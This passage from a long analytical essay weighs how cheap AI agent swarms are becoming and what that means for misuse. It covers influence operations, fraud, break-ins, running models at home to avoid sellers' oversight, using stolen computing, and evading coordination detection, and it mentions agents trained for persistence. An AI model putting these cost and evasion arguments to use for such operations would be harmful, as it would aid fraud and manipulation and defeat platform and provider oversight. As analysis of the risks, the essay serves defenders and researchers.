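Du finds the same split over a longer period. From 2020 to 2026, the price of cheap models halved about every 1.1 years and that of mid-priced models about every 1.6 years, while the price of the most expensive models showed no clear trend. These declines are much slower than MIT's because they don't account for how much the models improved. Du also groups models by price and counts a model as a flagship only if it costs more than $5 per million tokens read, so a model that becomes cheap drops out of the group. The study is useful evidence that companies keep selling expensive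 models, but it can't show how long any particular ability stays expensive.

### What a $6.5 million run would cost later

If a run costs C dollars today and its cost falls by a factor of f each year, it will cost C/f^t dollars after t years. The table applies this formula to the Navier–Stokes run for f = 3, 5 and 10. Gundlach and colleagues attribute a roughly threefold yearly fall to algorithms alone, and put the total fall at between fivefold and tenfold a year.

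| Yearly fall | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | Price per million written tokens after 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | $2.2 million | $722,000 | $241,000 | $1.85 |
| 5 times | $1.3 million | $260,000 | $52,000 | $0.40 |
| 10 times | $650,000 | $65,000 | $6,500 | $0.05 |

At $241,000, the run would still be a major expense for most small companies. At $52,000, it would cost less than many employees do in a year, and at $6,500, a determined individual could pay for it. The cost would fall to $1,000 in eight years at the slowest of the three rates and in just under four at the fastest.

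The last column assumes that the run would still need 130 billion written tokens. The fivefold row implies that by September 2029 a model slightly cheaper than today's GPT-6 Luna could match the unreleased model that OpenAI used in 2026. That seems plausible, given what OpenAI found when it compared Luna's predecessor with year-old frontier models. The tenfold row requires a model that either costs a tenth as much as Luna or finds the proof in far fewer tokens, which may happen but is a much bolder prediction.

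Prices had already fallen far by the end of September. At GPT-6.1 Sol's price, 130 billion written tokens cost $1.3 million, the amount the fivefold row reaches after a full year. Sol might still have been unable to find the proof, since it scores slightly below even Astra on most tests, and OpenAI used a stronger model than either.

The projection also leaves out the cost of the text agents read, which may fall faster than the cost of the text they write. From GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI lowered the price of written tokens by 20% and the price of cached text by 60%. The 60% cut would lower the estimated cost of the Navier–Stokes agents' cached reading from $1.8 million to about $730,000, and GPT-6.1 Sol's price would lower it to about $180,000.

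The table is right only if several conditions hold. The trend must last for three years, but Gundlach and colleagues measured it over only 19 months. It must also apply to thousands of agents working for days, but the measurements come mostly from exam questions. Someone must sell or publish a good enough model. If the leading laboratories keep such models to themselves, outsiders must wait until another developer catches up. The operator must also find enough chips at the listed price, which rising demand for computing could make difficult.

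The argument also assumes that the task stays the same. This is reasonable for a proof, since the Navier–Stokes equations will be no harder in 2029. It is less reasonable for a break-in, because the target's owners can also use cheaper agents to find and repair the weaknesses an attacker's swarm would look for. An attack that costs $6.5 million today may not work at all in three years. The trend is therefore better evidence that many people will be able to run large swarms than that those swarms will still be able to do harm.

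### Doubts about the trend

Benchmarks may make cheap models look better than they are. Denain concedes that distilled models do disproportionately well on them, so the price of real work may fall more slowly than the price of a given test score. A swarm spending days on an unsolved problem is also doing very different work from a model answering exam questions. Coding benchmarks are somewhat closer to agents' work, and GPT-6.1 Sol's results on them suggest that the savings extend at least partly to that work. Even if prices fell by a factor of only 2.5 a year, half the fivefold estimate, the Navier–Stokes run would still cost about $416,000 after three years, roughly a fifteenth of the original price.

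Denain also notes that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, meaning they are more likely to fail on problems unlike those they trained on. An operator can make up for some of this by trying again. If a cheap model costs a tenth as much per attempt and succeeds a third as often, each success still costs less than a third as much. Retrying works well when failures are easy to spot, as with a proof that a computer can check, but badly when nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one. It doesn't work at all if the cheap model never succeeds, and running a thousand copies doesn't help if they all share the same blind spot.

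There may also be a size below which a model can't be a good agent, however its developer trains it. Denain thinks this likely. Costs have fallen by only 1.7 times a year for the weakest models on GPQA-Diamond, which may be an early sign of such a limit. A model that is already tiny can't shrink much further, so most of the remaining savings have to come from better chips and serving methods. If all costs fell at that slower rate from now on, the Navier–Stokes run would still cost $1.3 million in three years, and the cost barrier would last much longer. But no one knows how small a capable agent can be. GPT-6 Luna sells for a hundredth of GPT-6 Astra's price and can use tools and carry out multi-step work, so costs can probably fall a good deal further before they reach a limit.

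Prices may also not reflect costs. A company may sell below cost to win customers and raise its prices later, in which case part of the fall is temporary. The open-weight trend is the best evidence against this, since many companies host the same models and few could afford to lose money on every request for long. Among open-weight models, prices still fell more than fourfold a year. That evidence isn't conclusive, because Gundlach and colleagues used the cheapest host at each date, which is the one most likely to be selling at a loss. They did exclude prices of zero, which they took to be promotions.

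A subsidy would matter less to someone who wants to run a swarm soon. That person pays the subsidized price, not the provider's full cost, and can use a cheap offer while it lasts. The offer may end soon, as Anthropic's subscribers found when they lost the use of OpenClaw.

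## The view that small, cheap swarms are enough to cause widespread harm

On the third view, swarms can already cause widespread harm at current prices. OpenAI's multimillion-dollar run solved one of the hardest problems in mathematics, but sending spam, defrauding people, faking public opinion and checking websites for known weaknesses take only persistence and modest skill, which cheap models already have. The cost of computing therefore keeps most people from attempting a Millennium Prize problem, which would harm nobody, but not from flooding a forum with posts.

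These jobs can also succeed even when most attempts fail. OpenAI wanted a proof about one particular set of equations, and a swarm that nearly found it would have been worth little, whereas a fraudster doesn't care which of a million people replies. If each attempt costs half a cent and one in a thousand works, each success costs $5, so a fraudster can still make money using a model that fails 99.9% of the time.

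### Ben Houston's ant colonies

In *Ant Colonies in the Machine*, the software developer Ben Houston (2026) predicts that colonies of small models will become a permanent nuisance online. Houston wrote the essay after researchers published about 18,000 posts that OpenAI's agents had left on a little-used German wiki, where the agents shared answers and notes. Similarly, no ant understands the whole operation, but each leaves signals for the others, and more workers follow the trails that lead to food. A colony of agents could likewise make progress even if most of its members failed. People try to keep ants out of the kitchen rather than eliminate them, and Houston expects people to end up treating small agents the same way.

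Houston considers hardware the strongest objection, since the best agents need large machines that use a lot of power, but argues that a colony doesn't need the best agents. Qwen3.5 0.8B, a model with 0.8 billion parameters, runs in a web browser with about 4 GB of memory, so it would fit on some smart TVs and cheap rented servers. Houston calls it "okay", saying it follows instructions and writes a bit of code. Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, is far more capable and runs on a gaming graphics card. It scores 52 on Artificial Analysis's main index, one point behind open-weight models about thirty to sixty times its size and 14 points behind Claude Fable 5.1.

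The argument holds only if one model has the strengths of both. Only the tiny one could run almost anywhere, but only the larger one, with over thirty times as many parameters, does well on tests. Houston expects a model as good as the larger one to need fewer than 10 billion parameters within a few years, but that could still be ten times the size of the one in the browser. Very cheap devices are also slow. *Relative Deterrence* (Henry, 2026) describes an October 2026 study in which Anthropic ran a model across fifteen cheap television boxes and got about one word every two or three seconds. Anthropic called this "signs of life" and not a threat already at large.

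Another objection is that language models have no urge to survive, and an agent stops when its task ends. Houston answers that developers already train agents to retry after a failure and work around obstacles, and that an agent that won't stop until its job is done behaves much like one that wants to live. This explains how a colony might keep going but leaves open who would start it. Houston expects people to train small models for persistence on purpose, and thinks a hobbyist could afford to.

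Persistence may not make up for a weak model, though. Fortuna and colleagues gave agents 24 faults to repair on small server clusters, with an hour for each. A single agent running Qwen2.5-7B fixed 9.2% of them. Teams of agents running the same model fixed between 0.4% and 4.6%, and used up to 24 times as much energy. With the newer Qwen3.5-9B, a single agent fixed 61.7%. The best team fixed 64.6% but used 2.9 times as much energy, and every other team did worse than the single agent. Changing the model made far more difference than adding agents. A colony with months to work and millions of targets has better odds than a team with an hour to repair one fault, but only if some of those targets are easy enough for its agents.

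### Swarms that pose as people

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026), the *Science* commentary that Kunst co-wrote, is about faking public opinion. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI-controlled agents that have lasting identities and memories, coordinate towards shared goals while varying their tone and content, adapt in real time to how people and platforms respond, need little human oversight, and can work across several platforms.

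Such a swarm could make a fringe opinion look like a majority one, because people judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think. It could also harass a journalist or politician with thousands of apparently unconnected accounts, or fill the web with false stories that future AI models would learn from. Schroeder and colleagues say these harms may happen, depending on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

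Proponents of this view argue that swarms are cheap, but don't estimate what one would cost. They say that language models write falsehoods inexpensively, that open-weight releases let more people use these models, and that a single operator could run thousands of personas. A rough calculation supports their claim about cost. Suppose each of 1,000 personas writes 50 posts a day of 100 tokens each, and reads 25 tokens for every one it writes. At GPT-6 Luna's price of $0.50 per million tokens written, the writing costs $2.50 a day. If reading costs a fifth as much per token, it adds $12.50, for a total of $15 a day, or about $450 a month. If prices keep falling at least fivefold a year, as Gundlach and colleagues estimate, the same swarm will cost less than $100 a month in a year's time.

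### The University of Southern California simulation

A cheap swarm is more dangerous if its agents can organise themselves. In *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025) tested whether agents can do this on a simulated social network modelled on X. All 50 agents ran the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B. Ten were operators, instructed to promote a political candidate and spread a hashtag. The other 40 played ordinary users, with profiles based on real Twitter accounts from the 2020 US election. Half of these users leaned towards the campaign's politics and half against.

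The researchers varied only what the operators knew. In one condition, each operator knew the goal but not who else was working towards it. In another, each operator also had a list of its teammates. In the last, the operators held a strategy session every five steps, in which each proposed three ideas and a separate agent merged them into a plan. The researchers ran each condition three times, for 50 steps each time.

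| | Goal only | Knew teammates | Strategy sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of operators' re-shares that went to other operators | 82% | 96% | 94% |
| Share of original posts with the hashtag | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Re-shares by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.75 | 1.02 | 1.19 |
| Comments by ordinary users, per operator post | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.33 |

Given only a list of names, the operators supported one another about as much as they did with regular meetings. The list also produced about three fifths of the total gain in re-shares by ordinary users. Agents that coordinate without meetings cost less to run, because they don't have to read one another's plans.

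The simulation also needed little computing. Each step took about an hour on two data-centre graphics chips, so a full run used about 100 chip-hours. If such a chip rents for $2 an hour, the run would cost about $200 for all 50 agents, or about $40 for the ten operators.

The simulation can't show whether the campaign would have worked on people, because the ordinary users and the operators were all copies of the same model, Llama. The spread of the hashtag showed how readily Llama repeats what other copies of Llama write. The operators also made up a fifth of the network, a far larger share than any swarm could expect on a real platform, and nobody tried to find them or suspend their accounts. The researchers themselves note that using a hashtag doesn't mean agreeing with it, that they used a single model and a single hashtag, and that three runs per condition are too few to detect small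 differences.

Ballon (2026), in *USC Study Finds AI Agents Can Autonomously Coordinate Propaganda Campaigns*, reports that the team later repeated the work with 500 agents and got consistent results. This addresses the concern about size but not the one about people. Luca Luceri, one of the researchers, told Ballon that such campaigns are "already technically possible". The simulation supports the coordination part of that claim.

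### Running agents on one's own hardware

If an operator rents a model, the seller can cut off access by closing the account. Houston points out that running an open-weight model removes this control.

Whether a machine can run a swarm depends on its memory. It must hold one copy of the model's weights (its parameters), plus a working memory for each agent that grows as the agent reads more text. Fortuna and colleagues calculated how many ten-agent teams different chips could hold, using 16 open-weight models whose weights take up between 5.7 and 50.3 GB. An 8 GB device could hold one or two teams. An A100, a data-centre chip from 2020, could hold 59 teams, or 590 agents. The choice of model mattered as much as the chip. Among models of similar size, one allowed 112 teams and another only seven, because some models need about ten times as much memory for each token of context.

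The high counts apply only to agents with little text in their context. Qwen2.5-7B uses 56 kB of memory per token, so an agent with 100,000 tokens of context needs 5.6 GB. Ten of them need 56 GB, which together with the model's weights nearly fills an 80 GB chip. A short context is enough for an agent that answers comments on social media, but not for one that spends hours working through a large program.

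The electricity needed to run agents costs very little. In *Local AI Agents in Power Electronics Simulation*, Li, Gunawardena and Li (2026) ran agents on a desktop device with 128 GB of memory, mostly using a model with 176 billion parameters. The device's graphics chip drew 33 to 38 watts while the model generated text. In one typical run, the chip generated about 22 tokens a second and used 1.7 joules per token. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, a million tokens would cost about 10 cents and take 13 hours to generate. Running four agents at once multiplied total output by 2.6 and increased power by only 1.6 watts.

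When an agent fails often, each success takes more money, and especially more time, than the low price per token suggests. Li and colleagues found that the agent repaired 73% of faulty circuit models, using about half a cent of electricity per success. When it had to build a model from a written specification, with a tight limit on tokens, it succeeded once in 48 tries. Including the failed tries, that success took about 46 cents of electricity and 70 hours. A weaker model used the least energy per run of any tested, but it repaired only 8 circuits in 111 runs, so each repair used more than twice as much energy as with the main model.

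The hardware costs about as much as the electricity. A top gaming card at $2,500 comes to about 10 cents an hour over three years of constant use, and electricity at its full rated power of 575 watts adds 11 or 12 cents. If the card runs ten small agents, each costs about 2 cents an hour, and all ten could run for a month for about $150, not counting the rest of the computer. The more capable agents in the Navier–Stokes run and Steinberger's project cost between $4 and $18 an hour.

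A cheap hosted model costs only slightly more than one run at home. At Luna's price, an agent that writes 26,000 tokens an hour and reads 14 times as many would cost about 5 cents an hour. So the main reason to run a harmful swarm at home is to avoid a seller who might notice it.

### How far open-weight models trail the frontier

The best open-weight models are about three months behind the best models on sale. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared them on 3 December 2026, using an Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, had the highest open-weight score, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Several earlier flagship open-weight models were roughly two to six months behind when they came out.

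Other measures give longer lags. In a May 2026 analysis, Epoch AI put the average lag since January at four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of six to seven months in cyberattack and defence skill as of October. *How far behind are open models?* finds a lag of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten on private ones, so public scores may make open-weight models look more up to date than they are.

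None of the leading open-weight models fits on a home computer. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters and would take up about 550 GB even at half a byte each, while a top gaming card holds 32 GB. Epoch AI estimated in August 2025, in a piece reproduced on Longterm Wiki, that models that do fit are 6 to 12 months behind frontier models, though the lag may be somewhat longer in real use.

For spam and fake comments, a lag of a year hardly matters, because models well over a year old could already write convincing posts. The lag matters more for breaking into computers, because it gives defenders with access to the best models about half a year to find and repair weaknesses before an open-weight model can find the same ones.

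### Computing that someone else pays for

Some operators don't pay even these small costs in full. On a flat-rate subscription, such as the $23 plan OpenClaw users can run agents on, the seller bears the cost of heavy use unless it sets a cap or blocks certain programs.

Running a swarm costs even less for someone who steals the computing. The owner of a stolen account pays the bill for its use, and people whose machines are used to run a model without permission pay for the electricity. Houston's colonies would run this way, using spare computing on devices that people have left switched on.

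A higher price doesn't deter an operator who uses stolen computing, but it makes the theft easier to notice. A charge of $6.5 million would alarm the owner of almost any account, while an extra $15 a day on a company's account could go unnoticed for months. Stolen computing therefore suits small swarms much better than large ones.

### What botnets and troll farms already do

Spam and fake accounts long predate language models and are already cheap. Schroeder and colleagues describe a market where private sellers run coordinated influence campaigns "at remarkably low costs". An operator who can already hire people or simple bots for very little would save little money by using a cheaper swarm.

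More output may not bring more influence. In 2016, Russia's state-backed Internet Research Agency ran a large campaign on Twitter. 1% of users saw 70% of its content, and researchers found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues reply that the agency also wanted to spread distrust, and that its reliance on human staff limited how fast it could work and how often it could try something new. Agents would remove those limits. But if the campaign failed because it mostly reached a few people who had already made up their minds, using a thousand more personas to reach the same people would fail too.

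An AI agent can reply to an individual and change its approach if that person loses interest. Ballon describes older bots, by contrast, as following fixed scripts, such as always re-sharing a certain account, which makes them repetitive and fairly easy to find. Schroeder and colleagues cite laboratory experiments in which conversations with language models shifted deep-seated beliefs. Nobody has shown that a swarm can change the beliefs of people who are scrolling past and never agreed to a conversation.

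The gain may be larger for break-ins. Henry argues that most people are secure because they aren't worth an attacker's time, since an attacker who must spend a week on one house will choose a richer one. Botnets weakened that protection, but their makers wrote them for particular devices and flaws. An agent that can figure out an unfamiliar system for 2 cents an hour would make many more targets worth attacking. Small models are still unreliable at this kind of work, as the server repairs showed.

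### Whether anyone has seen an autonomous campaign

Schroeder and colleagues give no example of a campaign that meets all five parts of their definition. The cases they describe involve less autonomy. Faked videos and recordings appeared in the 2024 elections in Taiwan, India, Indonesia and the United States. A pro-Kremlin network called "Pravda" copies articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI companies will collect them as training data. The network automates publishing on a large scale, but this doesn't require agents that hold conversations or adapt.

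The lack of known examples is only weak evidence that no such swarms exist, because a swarm that worked as intended would look like a crowd of ordinary people. Without such examples, though, the case for harm from fully autonomous propaganda still rests on simulations and on what the models can do separately. Spam and fraud need much less autonomy. A person can choose the targets and let a model write the messages, as criminals already do.

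### Whether defenders gain as much

Defenders pay the same low prices, and because reading is cheaper than writing, a platform can check a post for about a fifth of what it cost to write. But the platform has to check honest posts too, so when a swarm writes one post in twenty, checking costs four times what the swarm spent on writing. The platform spends less than the swarm only if the swarm writes more than a fifth of all posts. A large company can easily afford this, but a volunteer who runs a local forum may not.

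The USC simulation suggests that platforms could look for signs of coordination. On a scale where 1 means identical, the operators' posts had an average similarity of about 0.9, compared with about 0.6 for ordinary users. The operators were also roughly three times as likely as ordinary users to re-share the same posts as one another. Orlando and colleagues could measure both signs without judging whether any post was false. But nobody had told the simulated operators to hide, and Schroeder and colleagues expect better swarms to vary their style and timing to avoid this kind of detection.

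Platforms may not want to search hard for fake accounts, because these accounts add to the activity that companies report to advertisers. Luceri notes that removing them could reduce a platform's count of active users. According to Schroeder and colleagues, responding with friendly swarms wouldn't restore the balance either, because outrage spreads better than careful argument and an honest campaign can't use impersonation or deceit.

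In computer security, delay is often a bigger problem for defenders than cost. Ellis (2026), in *Offense Scales with Compute. Defense Scales with Committees*, argues that attackers can act at once while defenders wait for budgets and approvals, or depend on machines too old to update. In October 2026, for example, Epoch AI reported that its researchers had used the open-weight model GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases before users had received the fixes. Each attack cost roughly $1,000. The fixes already existed, so cheaper AI would have helped defenders only by getting them to users sooner. The attacks needed more computing power than a home computer has, since GLM-5.3's predecessor has 753 billion parameters, but thousands of people could afford $1,000 for an attack.

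Schroeder and colleagues suggest that platforms could also charge small subscription fees to deter networks of fake accounts. At $1 a month each, 1,000 personas would cost $1,000 a month, more than twice the estimate for their computing. Honest users would have to pay the fee too, and an operator could avoid it by taking over accounts whose owners had already paid.

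## Whether the most capable agents are becoming more expensive to use

Spam and fake accounts need only modest models, but the hardest work needs the best agents available, and those may not be getting cheaper. Watkins (2026), in *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up*, describes "model-year" pricing, in which old abilities get cheaper while the newest stay expensive. If each new ability arrives at a higher price than the last, then by the time ordinary operators can afford today's most powerful swarm, the richest will have moved on to a better one. The best swarms at any given time could therefore remain limited to the richest operators indefinitely.

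A rising bill doesn't show that the most capable agents are becoming more expensive to use, because they may be doing more work. An agent that finishes an eight-hour job for $20 costs four times as much as one that finishes a one-hour job for $5, but half as much for each hour of work it replaces. A fairer measure is the cost ratio, which is the cost of an AI's work on a task divided by what a person's work on it would cost. If an engineer charges $120 an hour, an agent that does an hour's worth of the engineer's work for $12 has a cost ratio of 10%.

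METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, so an hour of agent work that costs $7 may replace several hours of human work.

### Ord's estimate from METR's chart

METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, gives them more than a hundred software tasks and estimates how long each would take a skilled person. It then fits a curve to each model's results to show how the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. GPT-5's was about 2 hours and 17 minutes.

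METR also published a chart showing that an agent's time horizon rises with spending per task, then levels off. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025) uses this chart to estimate hourly costs by dividing the spending by the horizon at different points on each model's curve. The point with the lowest hourly cost is the model's "sweet spot". Its "saturation point" is at a higher level of spending, where spending 10% more lengthens the horizon by only 1%.

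The table gives Ord's figures for three models from 2025. He put a human software engineer at $120 an hour.

| Model | Lower hourly cost | Higher hourly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 at its sweet spot | $13 where its curve levels off |
| GPT-5 | $13 for 45-minute tasks | $120 for 2-hour tasks |
| o3 | $40 at its sweet spot | $350 for 1.5-hour tasks |

For GPT-5, this works out to about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one, so a task less than three times as long cost about 25 times as much. Models with longer horizons also tended to have higher hourly costs. Ord calls this "moderate evidence" that the hourly cost of the best agents is rising exponentially. If it is, METR's trend shows what agents can do regardless of cost, and ordinary use will fall further behind it.

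The evidence is thin, as Ord acknowledges. He had curves for only a few models and didn't plot hourly cost against release date. METR estimated the costs of GPT-5 and o3 from the prices of o1, an older and particularly expensive model. Ord thinks the true costs could be several times lower. Much of the upward trend depends on those two models. In a later discussion, he agreed that the data were enough to raise the question but not to answer it.

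### What individual runs cost

A reply to Ord, posted online in 2026, uses METR's records of individual runs instead of its chart. The author priced the tokens in each run and divided the result by the cost of a person doing the same task. The author then found each model's median cost ratio on the tasks it had solved that were close in length to its 50% time horizon. The ratio was roughly 3% for current frontier models and hadn't risen as horizons grew from minutes to hours. At that ratio, a task that takes a $120-an-hour engineer one hour would cost about $3.60 in tokens.

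The author also calculated how fast time horizons would have grown if companies had refused to pay more than a set share of what it costs to have a human do the task. For each task length, the calculation multiplies the chance that a model solves the task by the chance that a solution costs less than the cap. The affordable time horizon is the longest task length for which the product is at least 50%. Tighter caps shorten this horizon but hardly slow its growth. Since 2024, it has doubled every 3.0 to 3.3 months, whether the cap was a quarter, an eighth or a thirty-second of the human cost, or there was no cap at all.

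The reply and Ord's essay reach such different figures because the spending on METR's chart is a limit on what an agent may spend on any one task, not an average. METR calculates the horizon from all the tasks together, so solving a few very long tasks raises the horizon, and those tasks need a high limit. Once the limit passed $10, GPT-5's horizon grew mainly because the model was solving tasks of 4 to 16 hours. Ord's method divides that high limit by the much shorter horizon, in effect dividing the price of a four-hour task by less than two hours.

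Most tasks near the horizon cost far less than the limit. GPT-5's median cost for solving a task of one to two hours was $1.29. The reply applied a version of Ord's method to several models and got hourly costs of $5 to $59, which were 9 to 64 times the median cost of actual solutions. An error that varies this much between models can also create a false trend or hide a real one.

The reply is more convincing about what a typical success costs, because it counts what each run used. But an operator should budget for more than 3%. That figure leaves out failed attempts, and if half of all attempts fail and cost as much as the successes, the cost per success doubles to 6%. The figure is also a median, while the total cost of running many tasks depends on the mean, which a few very expensive runs can push much higher.

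The author concedes that agents may mostly solve the cheapest tasks of any given length, and trusts the trend more than the 3% figure. METR didn't record how many tokens each run read and how many it wrote, so the author assumed an equal split. METR also ran different models in different agent software, which affects how many tokens they use. The human costs of long tasks are also uncertain. When METR (2026) expanded its set of tasks in January, it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that took eight hours or more, and it used estimates for the rest. Ord commented on a draft of the reply but doesn't seem to have published an answer.

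The cost of using the most capable agents can rise quickly even if the cost ratio stays constant. A task at a two-hour horizon costs about $7 at a ratio of 3%. If the horizon doubles every three months, it reaches 32 hours after a year, and a task of that length costs about $115. Someone who always gives the best model the longest job it can do will therefore pay much more each year, while a two-hour task gets cheaper.

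### Prices and tests from 2026

The evidence from later models is mixed. When GPT-6 Astra came out, its tokens cost 2.5 times as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found that it tied with Claude Fable 5.1 for first place on its main index at about 40% of Fable 5.1's cost per task. *Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the price of its best general model in November from $50 to $40 per million output tokens. The best generally available models from OpenAI and Anthropic both cost less per token in November than in September.

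The highest-scoring agents still cost far more to use than agents that score almost as well. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested agents on long tasks in AI research and development. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest score, 0.790, but cost an average of $89.90 a task, more than five times as much as GPT-5.5, which scored 0.772 at $16.50. In July, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol came within one point of Claude Fable 5 at $1.04 a task, compared with $2.75.

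Harder tasks can make the premium larger. In *SWE Atlas* (2026), which tests agents on questions about code and on writing tests, the most efficient models ranged from Gemini 3 Flash, which passed about 15% of tasks at $0.35 each, to GPT-5.4, which passed about 40% at $1.90. Dividing cost by pass rate gives $2.33 per success for Gemini and $4.75 for GPT-5.4. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 cost more than GPT-5.4 but did worse. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), which tests agents on long jobs at a computer, found that agents would need disproportionately more tokens to finish the work they still leave undone.

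Agents already do easier work cheaply. On the office tasks in *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), such as sending emails, Claude Fable 5 succeeded 97.7% of the time at about 36 cents a task. Qwen3.5 did better than the best model of 2024, GPT-4, at about a hundredth of GPT-4's cost.

These comparisons of current models each cover a single period, so they show that the best performance costs extra but not whether the extra cost is growing. Exclusivity depends most on how long the premium lasts. Astra's premium lasted less than a month, until GPT-6.1 Sol came out. That short duration fits Denain's reply to Ord for Epoch AI.

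AI companies may raise prices as they prepare to go public, as Axios' *Don't get used to cheap AI* (2026) predicted in March. But even if every price doubled, a cost ratio of 3% would rise only to 6%.

The other part of Ord's argument, that extra spending on an agent brings less and less, has better support. METR (2026) tested this on the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR estimated from interviews with two prolific contributors and other evidence that each 1% improvement costs about $2,500 in human labour. It then spent more than $10,000 on agents working on the same problem, to find the budget beyond which people would achieve more for the same money. It estimated that budget at between $0 and $3,000, depending on the model.

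GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 made no real progress, while GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 made significant improvements. Newer models can therefore use more money productively, but in these tests people were still better value at large budgets. Most of the money went on experiments on rented chips, and METR thinks a better set-up would have needed fewer experiments. METR doubts this would have changed the result much, because the agents' progress had already slowed.

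### Why failures make long tasks expensive

A low cost ratio near the 50% time horizon doesn't mean that agents are cheap for tasks several times as long, because they fail at most of those. In 2025, Ord suggested that agents' success rate declines exponentially with task length, with the 50% time horizon as the half-life. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks and about 6% of four-hour tasks.

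Let h be the half-life, t the length of the task and c the agent's cost for each hour of task length:

chance of success = 2^(−t/h)

expected cost per success = c × t × 2^(t/h)

The second formula divides the cost of an attempt by its chance of success, a measure that METR traces to Erol and colleagues. A person's cost rises only in proportion to the task's length, t. If agents cost $5 an hour and people $100, agents are cheaper until 2^(t/h) reaches 20, at about 4.3 half-lives. Cutting the agents' price tenfold, to $0.50 an hour, moves the break-even point only to about 7.6 half-lives.

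The next table uses a half-life of 10 hours.

| Task length | Attempts per success | Agents at $5 an hour | Agents at $0.50 an hour | Person at $100 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 hours | 2 | $100 | $10 | $1,000 |
| 20 hours | 4 | $400 | $40 | $2,000 |
| 40 hours | 16 | $3,200 | $320 | $4,000 |
| 60 hours | 64 | $19,200 | $1,920 | $6,000 |
| 80 hours | 256 | $102,400 | $10,240 | $8,000 |

At $5 an hour, agents break even with people on tasks of about 43 hours. A tenfold price cut raises this to 76 hours, but doubling the half-life raises it to 86. An operator with a better model can therefore have an advantage that a rival can't overcome by buying ten times as many tokens. This would help the leading laboratories stay ahead on very long tasks even if older models became almost free.

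But success may not fall this steeply. Gus Hamilton reanalysed METR's data and found that agents may become less likely to fail as they get further into a task. Ord thinks Hamilton is probably right. In Hamilton's version, (t/h)^κ replaces t/h in the exponent, with κ between about 0.6 and 0.9 for leading models. If κ is 0.7, break-even comes at about 8 half-lives at $5 an hour and about 18 at $0.50, so price cuts help much more than they do with the steeper curve. The two curves fit the data about equally well and differ most for very long tasks, where there is little data. METR warns that its measurements are unreliable for horizons above 16 hours, so the half-lives of the latest agents are uncertain too.

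Both versions also assume that every new attempt has the same chance of success. But when METR gave GPT-5 tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, the model always solved about a third of them, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Retrying helps only with that last group.

### The cost of checking the work

Someone who retries a task has to know which attempt worked. Suppose a person checks every attempt, and each check takes a fifth of the time the person would need to do the task. At $100 an hour, checking adds $20 to the agent's $5 for each hour of task length, and break-even falls from 4.3 half-lives to 2. Making the agents free would raise it only to 2.3, so cheaper computing barely helps when people have to check every attempt.

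Some work is particularly expensive to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) gives the example of venture capital, where a reviewer may spend little time on a decision but has to answer for the outcome for years. It warns that companies will have an incentive to use agents even when they can't afford human oversight. An operator who doesn't mind causing harm has even less reason to pay for checks.

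Checking in stages can make long tasks much cheaper. In the table, an 80-hour task takes 256 attempts and costs $102,400 at $5 an hour. If the operator instead divides it into eight 10-hour stages, checks each one and repeats only those that fail, each stage takes two attempts on average. The resulting 16 attempts cost $800, and having a person spend two hours checking each one adds $3,200. The total of $4,000 is half of what a person would charge for the task.

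If a computer can do the checking, the total stays close to $800. Lean checks proofs, and good tests can check much software work. When the stages have a fixed length, the cost rises in proportion to the task's length rather than exponentially. The half-life model is therefore a poor guide to swarms whose agents can test their work as they go.

Many tasks are hard to divide. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could work on them in parallel. Its long tasks are more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems that make sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried. If a check misses an error, all the later stages may build on it.

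Harmful tasks also differ in how easy they are to check. An attacker can check some parts of a break-in immediately, such as whether a stolen password works. Spammers hardly need to check their work at all. Someone trying to change public opinion may wait months for any sign of success, and may never know whether the swarm caused it.

### Why a low cost ratio can still mean a large bill

The cost ratio shows whether agents are good value, not who can afford them. Suppose the Navier–Stokes run cost 3% of what people would have charged for the same amount of work. Its estimated $6.5 million would then have bought $217 million of human work, or about 1.8 million hours at $120 an hour. That is roughly what 900 people work in a year. It would be an extraordinary bargain that very few mathematicians could pay for. (The true ratio for that run is unknown, since nobody can say how long people would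 have needed to find the proof.)

A high cost ratio doesn't make an agent exclusive either. An agent that costs twice as much as an engineer for a ten-minute task is bad value, but almost anyone could afford the $40.

Agents could remain far cheaper than people while only a few operators could afford the largest swarms. If agents cost 3% as much as people for the same work, someone with $1,000 can buy about 280 hours' worth of human work, and an operator with $6.5 million can buy 6,500 times as much. If the cost of a fixed task keeps falling, the smaller operator will eventually be able to do what the larger one does now. By then the larger operator could be running longer tasks with more agents, but it will stay ahead only if the extra spending improves the results. In METR's NanoGPT tests, agents were worse value than people once the budget passed $3,000.

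## How much a larger swarm achieves for its cost

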